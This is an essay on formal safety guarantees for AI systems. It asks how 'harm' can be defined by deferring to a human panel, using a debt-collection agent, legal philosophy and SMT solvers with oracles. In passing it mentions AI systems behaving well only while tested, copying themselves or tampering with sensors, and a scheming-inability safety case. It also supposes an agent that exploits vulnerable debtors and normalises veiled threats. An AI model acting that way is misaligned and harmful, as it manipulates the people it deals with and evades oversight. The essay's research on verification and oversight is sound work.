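# Defining harm by human judgment inside formal safety guarantees

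## Formal guarantees and the problem of defining harm

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will not do some forbidden thing, given stated assumptions about the system and its surroundings. Engineers have such proofs for a few small, critical pieces of software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. In recent years, a group of AI researchers has been trying to get similar proofs for AI systems that act in the world. Unlike the proofs for kernels, a proof that these systems will do no harm requires a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to work with, which nobody has.

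Some proposals deal with this problem by leaving "harm" undefined. The formal text refers instead to the verdict of designated people or the outcome of a deliberative procedure. Deferring to human judgment is odd in a proof, since people make mistakes, disagree with one another and change their minds. But the ability to change their minds is also an advantage, because if people can keep revising what counts as harm, nobody has to define it correctly at the start.

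### What a guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework, which has three parts. The first two are mathematical descriptions: a world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Outsiders can audit this proof.

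Nora Ammann, one of the paper's seventeen authors, compared its goal to bridge engineering in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. By her account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s fell down within ten years, whereas civil engineers can now put a particular bridge's chance of collapse under a particular load below one in a million. She argued that testing alone will not provide that level of assurance for AI. Testers see only the cases they try, a system might behave well because it is being tested, and a powerful enough system will push the world into situations that no test covered. Reasoning about those untested cases requires a model.

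A running example will help. Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to negotiate repayment plans with people in debt, by text message. The world model describes how people with various incomes, arrears and histories respond to what the agent writes, and so which conversations are likely to come about. The specification requires that the agent send no message harmful to the recipient. To state this formally, write H(m, c) for a function that takes a message m and its context c (the recipient's situation and the conversation so far) and returns 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it is not. Logicians call a function with yes-or-no answers a predicate, so H is the harm predicate. The guarantee then has roughly this form:

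Pr[ within a year, the agent sends some message m in a context c with H(m, c) = 1 ] ≤ ε

The verifier computes the probability inside the world model, and ε is the risk that the lender or its regulator has agreed to tolerate. In the strictest version, ε is zero.

Much of the early criticism targeted the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about initial conditions. The standard reply is that the model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that can really happen. If the modellers cannot tell whether a debtor will read a message alone or in front of an employer, the model allows both, and the proof must cover both. The goal is soundness, meaning that whatever the verifier proves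 is true, given the stated assumptions.

A sound verifier relies on a cautious model, so it rejects many messages that would have done no damage. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents a theorem about guardrails, which are programs that decide whether another program may run. It shows that no algorithmic guardrail can block every member of a non-trivial set of dangerous programs without also blocking some programs outside the set. A designer must therefore let some dangerous programs run or block some harmless ones, and people who want guarantees choose to block harmless ones. That seems tolerable for a debt agent, which can always send a bland message that somebody has already approved.

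But the theorem starts from a dangerous set that somebody has already marked out. So does the formula above, which takes H for granted.

### Why harm is the hard part

Many useful specifications don't mention harm. In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, one participant defending the approach gave two examples: an AI will never copy itself to an external computer, and an AI will never tamper with a certain sensor. An engineer can define both in terms of files, ports and voltages. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, predicts that AI coding tools will make it practical to prove such specifications widely. It claims this benefit only for aspects of a system that someone can formally define.

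The meaning of a message is not one of those aspects, at least not yet. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a formal guarantee about the actions an AI agent can take, but it excludes truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation because they depend on interpreting what the agent's output means. The debt agent could satisfy such a guarantee by sending every message through the approved channel, to the right person, at a permitted hour, and one of those messages could still frighten somebody into taking out a payday loan.

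Practical work has gone where specifications are easiest to write, perhaps for that reason. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on the same pattern, which has also shown interest in public deliberation over specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. In an interview about the turn to cybersecurity, ARIA (2025) gave speed as a reason, since society may have little time before AI changes it and feedback comes faster in information technology. That is a reasonable motive, unrelated to defining harm. Still, Ammann remarked in the podcast that for software the safety specifications "fall out quite naturally", which seems less likely in a field such as debt collection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among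 its priorities. The three lines of research it gives as illustrations are turning learned algorithms into verified code, building world models, and assembling systems from verified components, and they do not include how to specify what counts as harm.

Defining harm is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Suppose the agent writes, truthfully, that an unpaid debt may end in court. One reader finds this useful and another considers it a threat, though both have understood the message. Or suppose the agent proposes a repayment plan that the debtor gladly accepts but can keep to only by leaving the heating off. A definition of harm has to classify each of these cases as harmful or not, so whoever writes it also settles a moral dispute.

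A specification can also miss cases that nobody thought of. An agent that talks to a hundred thousand people may notice that a certain debtor makes spelling mistakes late on Friday nights, and agrees to more on those nights than on any others. A drafter working from the history of human debt collectors would be unlikely to include a clause for that. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* uses information theory to argue that some gap will always remain, because any specification of an ambiguous concept whose meaning lies outside the specification, with "harm" as the chief example, is necessarily incomplete. The argument doesn't establish how wide the gap is, and a good rulebook for debt messages might miss very little. But an agent that searches hard for messages that work may well find whatever gap there is.

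A definition of harm can also go out of date. English creditors could have debtors imprisoned until the Debtors Act of 1869 ended the practice for most debts, so a lender's rulebook from 1860 would have treated a mention of prison as ordinary information about the consequences of not paying. Clerks who apply a rulebook can reinterpret an old clause, and often do so well before anyone amends it, but a verifier applies H exactly as written until someone changes it.

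People can change H, but the old proof does not cover the new specification, so somebody has to produce another and may have to retrain the agent before any proof succeeds. One commercial argument for the framework is that many systems can share a single specification, which spreads the expense of writing it. Sharing also makes the specification more expensive to change, because every system that relies on it then needs a new proof. This expense, together with habit, could lead to lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change a value, definition or rule in practice, even if the formal rules allow it. The framework does not make lock-in inevitable. A lender, for example, could deploy the agent for three months at a time and require a new proof against the current specification before each renewal.

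### Handing the question to a panel

Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, raised the difficulty himself in the podcast, saying he was unsure whether anyone could "encode meaningful representations of harm". When the host suggested that a well-trained chatbot might already be more ethical than anything one could write down, Goldhaber answered that he would prefer a specification drawn from many points of view. Ammann added that deliberation does more than add up fixed preferences, because people who talk to their neighbours learn what they care about and may then vote differently.

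In the online discussion of the paper, a sceptical commenter split the problem into two steps: getting access to all the relevant facts inside the AI's predictions, then defining harm in terms of those facts. The commenter thought the first step was the real obstacle and the second was unnecessary, because humans could judge most kinds of fact by hand, "though this does have some issues". The cases for and against deferring to human judgment both depend largely on how serious those issues are.

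For the debt agent, the lender appoints a panel of 15 people. A clause in the specification replaces the definition of harm and states that H(m, c) = 1 exactly when the panel would judge message m, in context c, harmful to the recipient. The panel's combined answer to one such question is its verdict. In computer science terms, the panel is an oracle, a source of answers that a program or a proof can consult without being able to inspect how they were produced. The verifier can use the fact that the panel judged a certain message harmful, but it has no access to the panel's reasons.

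Defining harm by a panel's vote changes all three difficulties. The vote determines whether the message about court is harmful. The specification needs no clause for the Friday-night messages, because the panel can consider them when they arise. If opinion shifts, as it did about debtors' prison, the verdicts can shift too without a change to the specification's text. Young's argument also applies less strongly, since the specification no longer tries to describe harm and only names the people to ask.

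The guarantee, however, depends on what the panel would say about each message. The agent may send thousands of messages a day, and fifteen volunteers cannot read them all, let alone all the messages it might have sent. The guarantee is therefore mostly about judgments the panel will never make. A guarantee is checkable if someone with limited time and few human answers can confirm that it holds. Without this property, even a sound guarantee can be of little use to a regulator.

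Dalrymple and colleagues seem ambivalent about human judgment. In their definition of guaranteed safe AI (Definition 3.1), they say that the criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. Yet when they rank ways of specifying safety, on a scale that goes up to Level 7, they put evaluation by a pool of human judges at Level 1. Level 4 is a specification in formal logic with learned components that represent human concepts. For the debt agent, Level 1 would mean people reading what the agent produces and objecting when they see fit. Level 4 might be a rule that no plan takes more than a fifth of a debtor's income and no message is threatening, with a model trained on human examples determining what counts as "threatening".

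The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because people do different work in each. In the definition, people deliberate beforehand and decide what the specification should contain, while at Level 1 they rate outputs afterwards. For a guarantee, the paper requires a mathematical description of acceptable effects and a proof that others can audit, and ratings from fifteen people provide neither.

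Deferral combines a formal specification, as at Level 4, with a group of human judges who determine H, as at Level 1. A verifier can reason about the specification, so the low rank of Level 1 does not settle how good deferral is, but the formal logic does not improve the panel's judgment. It is still unclear what a proof establishes when it contains a term whose value depends on fifteen people, most of whose answers are unknown. Deferral may also lead to lock-in. The verdicts can change, but the specification must fix who sits on the panel, what they read, how they deliberate and how their votes combine, and those rules may turn out to be as hard to change as any definition of harm would have been.

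## Ways a specification can refer to human judgment

Two lenders could both specify that a message is harmful exactly when the panel would judge it harmful, and still end up with different guarantees, because that clause doesn't specify who is on the panel, when the members judge, whether anyone has to ask them, or whether they can be wrong.

### What the clause leaves open

The lender could name fifteen people, name fifteen offices (such as the head of a local debt charity), or choose a panel by lottery from the adults of a town. Named people retire and die, while an office passes to its next holder without anyone editing the specification. With a lottery, "the panel" refers to nobody until the draw, so the drafter has to say whether H depends on what one particular panel concludes or on what most of the possible panels would conclude.

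Philosophers have long studied definitions of this kind, and call a concept response-dependent if whether something falls under it depends on how certain people would respond to it in certain conditions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne 1995) gives a simple pattern for moral wrongness, on which an action is wrong if any being of a specified sort, considering it under specified conditions, would disapprove of it. The word "any" means that the judges must be unanimous. If some disapprove and others approve, the action is neither permissible nor impermissible, and Vallentyne accepts a few such cases. A harm predicate has to return 1 or 0 even when the judges disagree, so a specification also needs a voting rule.

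The panel could rule on sample messages before deployment, on each message as the agent is about to send it, or on the whole year's messages at a review in December. Law uses both early and late judgment, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A legislature that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" may delay punishment until an administrative body has issued regulations defining a fair rate for that industry. Someone who must take "reasonable care" may learn what that required only from a court, after the accident. A verifier can use early rulings, but it has to finish before the late ones exist.

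Whether anybody has to ask the panel changes the formula most. Here are three versions:

Condemned: H(m, c) = 1 if and only if the panel has voted on m in c and found it harmful.

Not cleared: H(m, c) = 1 unless the panel has voted on m in c and found it harmless.

Hypothetical: H(m, c) = 1 if and only if the panel would find m harmful in c if somebody asked.

If only messages the panel has condemned count as harmful, every unread message is harmless, and an agent could keep its guarantee by writing faster than the panel's fifteen members can read. If every message counts as harmful until the panel clears it, the proof is easy, but the agent can send only texts from an approved list. The hypothetical version covers everything the agent might write, but nobody knows most of the values of H. A drafter can also extend this version to deliberators who never meet.

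Another problem with hypothetical questions, known as the chameleon problem, is that creating the conditions for a judgment can change what is being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains it in discussing the philosopher Crispin Wright. A red chameleon sits in the dark on a green carpet. Turning on the light to judge its colour makes it turn green, so the rule "it is red if an observer would judge it red in good light" gives the wrong answer. Something similar could happen with the debt agent. A reminder that arrives an hour before a late fee is due may help the debtor, but the fee will have been charged by the time a panel has met to discuss the reminder.

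Wright's repair moves the conditions to the front. For the panel it would read:

If the panel meets, properly informed, to consider m in c, then H(m, c) = 1 if and only if it finds m harmful.

That may work for a theory of colour, but in a specification it gives H no value for any message the panel never considers, which is nearly all of them. It is probably better for the panel to judge from a written file that describes c as it stood with no panel involved, much as courts judge past events, although the quality of the file then limits the quality of the verdict.

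### The 2026 panel or the sitting panel

Suppose the lender appoints its panel in 2026 and the agent is still at work in 2040. Write V(P, t, m, c) for the vote that panel P would give at time t if somebody asked about message m in context c, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The clause could then mean either of these:

Fixed: H(m, c) = V(P2026, 2026, m, c)

A moving specification sets H(m, c) = V(Ps, s, m, c), where s is the day the agent sends m and Ps is the panel sitting on that day.

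The fixed version keeps both the people and their views constant. V(P2026, 2040, m, c) would instead be the answer of those of the fifteen still alive in 2040, with fourteen more years of experience. Nobody can put a new question to the people of 2026 as they were, so a fixed reference soon has to rely on records of old votes or on a model that predicts their votes.

López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, illustrates the difference with two definitions of "funny". Under the first, a thing is funny if it tends to amuse us when we pay proper attention, and under the second, if it tends to amuse us as we actually are. Both give the same result for *The Simpsons* today, but they would give different results if everybody's sense of humour changed and the show no longer amused people. López de Sa thinks most of us would say that the show would then not be funny, which makes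 "funny" a moving reference.

Harm doesn't seem to work quite like that. Vallentyne worries about what he calls depraved reactions. If a whole society came to approve of torture for fun, a moving account of wrongness would make torture permissible there. The same problem could arise in debt collection, in a milder and more likely form. Suppose that lenders' agents send so many veiled threats during the 2030s that by 2040 most people take them for ordinary reminders. The panel sitting in 2040 clears them, so the guarantee holds while the agent sends them, even though the 2026 panel would have condemned every one. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this objection about cruelty to animals. He argues that if everyone came to accept such cruelty, that would show only that people had got worse.

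That looks like a case for fixing the panel, but Vallentyne also shows that once a drafter has fixed the judges, their views and the conditions, the same features of an action always provoke the same disapproval, and wrongness is nothing more than having those features. He draws a comparison with water. We identify water as the clear stuff that flows in rivers, but being water means having a certain chemical structure, and water would keep that structure even if something else filled the rivers. In the same way, the 2026 panel serves only to pick out some very long list of features of messages, and harm is whatever has those features.

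A fixed reference to human judgment is in effect an unwritten definition of harm. It fixes the ideas of 2026 as firmly as a rulebook would, but people can read a rulebook. If a lender's panel had been fixed in 1860, the lender could still mention debtors' prison to borrowers, because the panel would not judge that harmful. This equivalence assumes that the panel's response depends only on features of the action. If votes also depend on whether a panellist has had lunch, or on the previous case, then no list of those features will match the votes, and fixing the panel also preserves this noise.

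A moving reference leaves open which date's judgments count. Vallentyne distinguishes accounts that use people's responses at the time of the action from those that use responses at the time somebody makes the claim. Suppose the agent sends a message in 2031 and an auditor checks it in 2034. If the 2034 panel decides, a lender can do everything right in 2031 and learn three years later that it broke its guarantee. Lenders would therefore want to use the date of sending, but a debtor who suffered from something that nobody recognised as harmful in 2031 might prefer the date of the audit.

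A definition of harm probably needs some references to human judgment that are fixed at one date and some that move as judgments change. Whether a phrase humiliates somebody depends on current manners, so a panel from 2026 would be a poor guide in 2040. But a repayment plan can leave somebody without heating however anyone reacts to it. For wrongness, Vallentyne mentions a compromise that keeps the reference moving but counts only the responses people would have if they were, for instance, fully informed and benevolent. He thinks this reduces the problem of depraved reactions. It also moves the specification further from the judgments of people who can actually be asked.

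### Hart's scorer

A panel can settle a question without getting it right. Hart illustrates this with a game. Players without an official scorer apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings nobody may challenge. The score is now, in a sense, whatever the scorer says it is, but the scoring rule is unchanged and the scorer's job is to apply it. If a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts because the ruling is final, but the ruling is still wrong.

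Hart then imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer cannot make a mistake, because there is no other standard for the correct score.

The two games also differ in what people other than the scorer are doing when they talk about the score. In cricket, a player who says "that was a run" is applying the rule unofficially. In scorer's discretion, the player can only be predicting the scorer's decision. The same difference arises when a debt charity complains about a message that the panel has cleared. If the panel's job is to detect harm, the charity may be right and the panel wrong. If the panel's vote is what makes a message harmful, the charity has only predicted the vote wrongly. The agent would be trained to produce harmless messages in the first case, and messages that fifteen particular people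 will let through in the second.

Leaving out the panel and the date, and writing V(m, c) for the verdict, the two readings are:

Constituting: H(m, c) = V(m, c) by definition.

Detecting: H(m, c) has a meaning of its own, the specification uses V(m, c) in its place, and the two may differ.

The verifier works with V either way, so the proof is identical. The difference is in what the panel's members think they are doing when they vote, and whether anyone treats a bad verdict as bad. Hart says that a game can survive occasional wrong rulings, but if they become frequent and the players go along with them, the players are no longer playing cricket, even if the rulebook hasn't changed. A debt panel could change in the same way, and no check of the formal text would reveal it. An appeal panel would not remove the risk because, as Hart points out, appeals have to end somewhere, and the people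 who make the final decision can err or cheat too.

Hart can tell the two games apart only because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning. Harm has a core too. For example, a message that threatens a debtor's child can be judged harmful without debate. Outside the core, general words do not settle the case and an official has to choose, which Hart calls open texture. He goes further on the "fair rate" and says there is no single correct answer to find, only a reasonable compromise between interests. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that he accepted that judges have discretion and denied only that it turns their work into scorer's discretion.

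The same mixed answer seems right for harm. In plain cases the panel detects it, and in doubtful ones, such as the truthful message about court, the panel partly decides what will count. A drafter can make use of this by writing some plain cases into the formal text and sending the rest to the panel:

H(m, c) = 1 if m demands more money than the recipient owes; otherwise H(m, c) = V(m, c).

Law does something similar. Hart explains that the law can flatly forbid killing, while it requires only "due care" in much else, because very few considerations ever outweigh a death. The lender can also use plain cases to test the panel, by slipping some into its workload and checking whether the members still condemn them.

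### Whether a vote can make something harmful

In Plato's dialogue, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. But Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an act pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. Wright turned this disagreement into a test for whether judgments made under good conditions determine a quality or only track it.

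The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four requirements for judgments that determine a quality. Anyone who understands the concept must be able to see, without investigation, that judgments made under good conditions match the facts. The description of good conditions must have real content rather than amount to "whatever it takes to be right". It must not presuppose facts about the quality in question. There must be no better explanation of the match than that the judgments determine the facts. On Wright's account, colour meets these requirements but shape does not, since measuring with a ruler can show that a visual judgment of shape is wrong.

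Moral qualities fail as well. Wright's example is the judgment that somebody's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge of that must be attentive, well informed and morally suitable, and nobody can say who is morally suitable without relying on some moral facts. Requiring a morally suitable judge also comes close to guaranteeing a correct answer by fiat.

If a panel clause calls for "fifteen adults from the electoral register, sober, with two days' briefing", an auditor can check that the panel fits the description, but nothing in the concept of harm ensures that its members will judge harm correctly. If the clause calls for "fifteen people with sound judgment about harm", their judgments are correct almost by definition, but the lender can't appoint them without already knowing which messages are harmful. Any panel the lender can appoint is therefore, at best, a fallible detector of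 harm. The lender can stipulate that "harmful" in this document means whatever the panel says, but it can't make debtors mean the same thing by the word.

The two roles might fit together as they do in baseball. VanKammen and Rea, in *A Dilemma for Conferralism*, describe the philosopher Ásta's view that an umpire confers the property of being a strike. On this view, a pitch is a strike because the umpire calls it one, and the umpire makes the call by trying to see whether the ball passed through the strike zone. Likewise, the panel's vote confers the status of being ruled harmful, but the members are looking for harm itself when they vote. This is probably the most sensible way to read H.

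VanKammen and Rea object that an umpire's authority must come from somewhere. The league appoints the umpire, but the league has authority only because players, umpires and fans recognise it, so the chain of authority is either circular or ends with an authority that nobody conferred. They are criticising a general theory of social properties, and their objection does not stop a lender from using a panel. But it does draw attention to the awkward fact that the lender appointed this panel and the debtors had no say.

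### Two terms left open in practice

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but the safety case does not define severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six outside reviewers, cites another Google DeepMind paper for the company's position. In that paper, the company describes severe harms as those that significantly harm humanity and calls deciding which harms qualify "the purview of society" rather than its own.

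The reviewers objected that society has reached no consensus on the matter, so the company had to say what scale of harm its argument covered. They wrote that nobody can carry out an external review without a full definition. That seems right, even though the company's modesty was reasonable. A legislature that leaves "fair rate" undefined also names the body that will define it, but "society" has no membership list, meetings or voting procedure, so nobody can ask it for a definition.

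The reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The threshold proved hard to apply. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after releasing faulty software in 2012, as a clear historical case of severe harm, but that loss appears to fall short of their $1 billion figure.

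Statutes also leave terms to human judgment. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London in 1983 translated about 50 pages of the 73-page act into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rules break citizenship down into simpler and simpler conditions until they reach ones the act does not define. For many of these, the user answered a factual question, such as whether Peter was born in the UK. Others needed an expert to decide, for example, whether somebody had the right of abode under an earlier immigration act.

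The act includes several of the choices that the lender faces. One provision allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to read "twelve months" as "six years" if he thinks fit. The group wrote a separate rule for this, which refers to an office holder's actual decision because it applies only if the Secretary of State so decides. Another provision makes a fixed reference to the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force", meaning just before the new act began.

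The act also has a default for cases that nobody can settle. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows otherwise. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the act makes no provision for parents who later turn up and do not qualify. A lender that treats unread messages as harmless would likewise need a rule for messages that the panel condemns after the agent has sent them.

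The act's vague terms include "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". According to the paper, the program assumed that such terms applied and attached the assumption to its answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The program reached that conclusion without anyone assessing Peter's character, and the conclusion holds whatever an assessor would have said about him. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, instead summarises the program as leaving such terms for the user to confirm.

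## What a proof establishes when harm is left to an oracle

The Imperial College program could use "good character" without a rule defining it. A verifier can treat harm the same way, as an uninterpreted predicate H, a symbol that could stand for any yes-or-no function of messages and contexts. The only built-in rule is that H always has the same value for the same message in the same context.

The tools for this are routine. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a formula true, using built-in rules for matters such as arithmetic, or shows that none exist. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent built a competitive solver for uninterpreted functions with no human-written code. It is harder to find something worth proving about a symbol that could mean anything.

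A solver proves a claim by showing that no counterexample exists. For the debt agent, a counterexample is a message the agent can send that H marks as harmful. If the formula describing such a message is unsatisfiable (nothing makes it true), the lender has an oracle-relative guarantee, which is a proof that the agent satisfies its specification if the oracle's answers are taken as given. The value of this guarantee depends on what information about H the lender has given the solver.

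### Clearing every message first

Suppose the lender has given the solver no constraints on H. Then any agent that sends a message without asking the oracle fails verification, however polite the message. If the agent sends "Your payment is due on Friday", for example, H could be a function that labels only that message harmful, and the solver will return that function as a counterexample.

The proof succeeds only if the agent asks before it acts. A small program, sitting between the agent and the phone network, would do the following with each message m in context c:

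1. Look for a verdict on m in c in the record.
2. If there is none, put the question to the panel and record the verdict.
3. Send m if the verdict is "not harmful", and otherwise discard it.

The proof assumes only that a recorded "not harmful" means H(m, c) = 0. If H is by definition the panel's vote, this is true as long as nobody tampers with the record. Every message that goes out then has H(m, c) = 0, whatever function H is, and the tolerated risk ε is zero. The proof doesn't need a world model, because it doesn't depend on how debtors respond or why the agent wrote the message. An engineer only has to verify a few lines of ordinary code.

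The guarantee is a good one, but it requires an impractical amount of human labor. If the agent writes 10,000 messages a day and each of the 15 panel members spends two minutes on each message, the panel needs 5,000 person-hours every day, or 333 hours per member. With eight-hour shifts, the lender would need 625 people, enough for about 42 panels, and would have to specify which panel's judgment defines harm. Working the same shifts, 42 human debt collectors could write all the messages themselves at two minutes each.

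Reusing old verdicts has limited value because H depends on the context as well as the message. "You can still pay by Friday" needs a separate verdict for a debtor whose wages arrive on Monday. If c includes the full conversation and the time of day, the same message and context may never occur together twice. The lender could have the panel clear a template for all debtors at once, but that assumes H gives the template the same verdict in every context.

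The guarantee also covers only what the agent sends, so an agent that sends nothing satisfies it, as does one whose reminders all arrive too late to help.

### Assuming something about harm

The lender can reduce the number of questions by adding axioms, which are statements about H that the solver may take as true. The proof then holds for every H that satisfies the axioms. One possible axiom is that a message is harmless if the recipient never sees it. A more useful one is that if a monthly repayment is harmless for a given debtor, so is any smaller monthly repayment.

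If the agent can offer plans from £5 to £200 a month in steps of £5, there are 40 possible offers. The panel would have to judge all 40 for each debtor without the axiom, which lets one verdict that £200 is harmless show that all 40 are harmless. If the highest harmless offer is below £200, a search that halves the range each time finds it in at most six questions.

A real panel might reject both axioms, even though they look obvious. A debtor's employer may read a message that the debtor never sees. A plan of £5 a month can stretch a debt over decades while the interest grows, and some panellists would surely call that harmful. If the panel would condemn even one plan that the axiom clears, the theorem is still true of panels that satisfy the axiom, but it doesn't apply to this one.

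An outright contradiction is worse. If a recorded verdict conflicts with an axiom, no function H fits everything the lender has given the solver. The solver then finds no counterexample for any agent, even one that sends only threats, and returns "unsatisfiable" each time. The lender can guard against this by first checking that the axioms and verdicts are consistent with each other, but the check catches only conflicts with verdicts already given.

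Axioms about harm in general can fail in less visible ways, for example by assuming that whether a message was harmful depends only on what happened to the debtor afterwards. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, proposes a formal definition of harm based on causal models. It shows that any purely factual definition fails to identify harmful actions in certain scenarios, because it leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A debtor whose arrears shrink after the agent's message looks unharmed, unless a charity would have got the whole debt cancelled had the message not been sent.

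The lender could avoid the risk by writing an axiom into the specification, making it true by stipulation. The clause about demanding more money than the recipient owes works this way. But then the drafter, rather than the panel, defines that part of harm. An axiom about H is either a prediction of the panel's judgment, which can be wrong, or a rule that overrides that judgment.

### Arguing from recorded verdicts

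The lender could collect evidence instead of assuming anything. Suppose the panel judges 3,000 messages before launch and finds them all harmless. Those verdicts settle H for only 3,000 pairs of message and context. Logically, the proof covers just those cases, and the solver can still build a counterexample from any other message. To draw conclusions about unjudged messages, the lender needs an axiom that similar messages get the same verdict, a trained model that predicts the panel's verdicts, or statistics.

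Statistics can give the lender a partial guarantee. If the 3,000 messages were a random sample of what the agent writes, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one message in a thousand is harmful. At 10,000 messages a day, that still allows nearly ten harmful ones every day. The lender wanted a guarantee that the agent would send no harmful messages in a year. To push the chance of any harmful message below 1% over 3.65 million messages, the lender would need about 1.1 billion clean verdicts by the same calculation, which is 300 times as many verdicts as it would take to judge every message the agent sends that year.

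The calculation also assumes that next year's messages will resemble the sample. If an agent found a new way to get people to pay, that assumption would fail without anyone noticing. Other protocols reduce the number of questions people must answer by having AI systems argue over which ones people need to settle, but these protocols make their own assumptions.

### Letting a solver choose the questions

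The lender does not have to choose the questions in advance. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) gives exact rules for a solver that consults an oracle as it runs. They developed the method because some functions are much easier to run than to describe in logic. In one example, the task was to find three primes whose product is 76. CVC4, an established solver, failed using a recursive definition of "prime". Their method used a separate program to test whether a number is prime, and found an answer in under a second.

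In the debt example, the formula says that the agent can send m in c and that H(m, c) = 1. Let A be the list of verdicts so far. The definitions are then:

Satisfiable: there is a message and context that make the formula true for every H that agrees with A.

Unsatisfiable: no message, no context and no H that agrees with A make the formula true.

While neither holds, the solver needs more answers. It gets them in a loop:

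1. Search for a message, a context and some H that agree with A and make the formula true.
2. If there are none, stop and return "unsatisfiable", together with A.
3. Otherwise, put that message to the panel and add the verdict to A.
4. If the panel condemns the message, stop and return it as a real counterexample. If not, go back to the search.

Polgreen and colleagues prove that whenever the loop returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", the result is correct. The loop can return "unsatisfiable" long before the panel has answered every possible question. For an agent that asks before acting, it does so at once, because no H makes the formula true. With the axiom about repayments, it can do so after one verdict. Without such structure, each "not harmful" verdict rules out only one message, and the solver proposes another.

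They also prove that the loop always ends if the oracle has finitely many possible questions and the background theory is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can settle every formula in it. At worst, the solver asks the oracle every possible question. This guarantee doesn't help the lender, since there are about 10^229 strings of 160 letters and spaces.

The solver returns A along with its result. This would be very useful to a regulator, because an auditor can see exactly which human verdicts the proof relied on and check a few of them with a new panel.

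The oracle also has to be functional, which means that it always gives the same answer to the same question. People don't reliably do this. If the panel clears a message in March and condemns it in June, the two verdicts contradict each other, and under the paper's general definitions a problem with contradictory assumptions counts as both satisfiable and unsatisfiable. The algorithm avoids the contradiction by looking up the old answer instead of asking again, but this also hides the panel's change of mind. The lender would do better to make the date part of the question, so that both verdicts can stand, though the March verdict then proves nothing about June. Dates won't help when majority verdicts on different but connected questions contradict each other, which is a problem for the voting rule to solve.

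A panel could also give more than a yes or no, because the general framework lets an oracle's reply add a whole formula. For example, the panel might judge one message harmful and add that every message mentioning the debtor's employer is harmful too. One such reply could replace thousands of verdicts. But general replies can conflict with one another, and the guarantee that a problem is never both satisfiable and unsatisfiable applies only to oracles that return plain values.

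With oracles, the prototype Delphi solved 9 of 12 school mathematics problems and 104 of 112 problems about the stability of controllers. CVC4, without oracles, solved 5 and 16. But all the oracles were programs that Delphi could call repeatedly within a ten-minute limit, whereas the debt panel could judge only five messages in that time.

The mainstream solver cvc5 has since added oracle functions through *declare_oracle_fun*, which lets a user attach a program to a symbol, though the documentation still labels it experimental. The nearest thing to an oracle for harm is Logitext, a system presented in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026). Logitext represents a content-moderation policy as a formula whose parts are clauses in English. For example, a message is disruptive if it addresses a group, targets that group by a trait such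 as nationality or race, and expresses bias, violence or genocidal intent. A solver handles the "and" and the "or", while a language model determines whether each clause is true of a message, as the panel would.

Logitext can also search for a message that fits a policy. The solver chooses which clauses should be true and which false, and the language model tries to write a message to match. If the model fails after a fixed number of attempts, the solver discards that combination, and it returns "unsatisfiable" when no combinations are left. For Polgreen and colleagues, that result means no such message exists, but in Logitext it may only mean that the language model failed to write one. Logitext's result may be good enough for testing a moderation policy, but it would be unsound as a proof that an agent cannot send a harmful message.

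The model's judgments can be wrong too. Oh and colleagues used a small model to run each message through one policy 100 times, and found that the model usually got a given clause either right every time or wrong every time, so asking again would not expose most mistakes. Some mistakes did not change the policy's result because the clause was one of several joined by "or".

In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), a language model only suggests where the solver should look. The solver certifies every result independently, so a bad suggestion can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. This works because the solver has the full rules for arrays, a way of storing data, to check against. It has no such rules for harm, so a verdict from a panel or a model has to enter the proof as a premise.

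### Logic for the facts, people for the judgment

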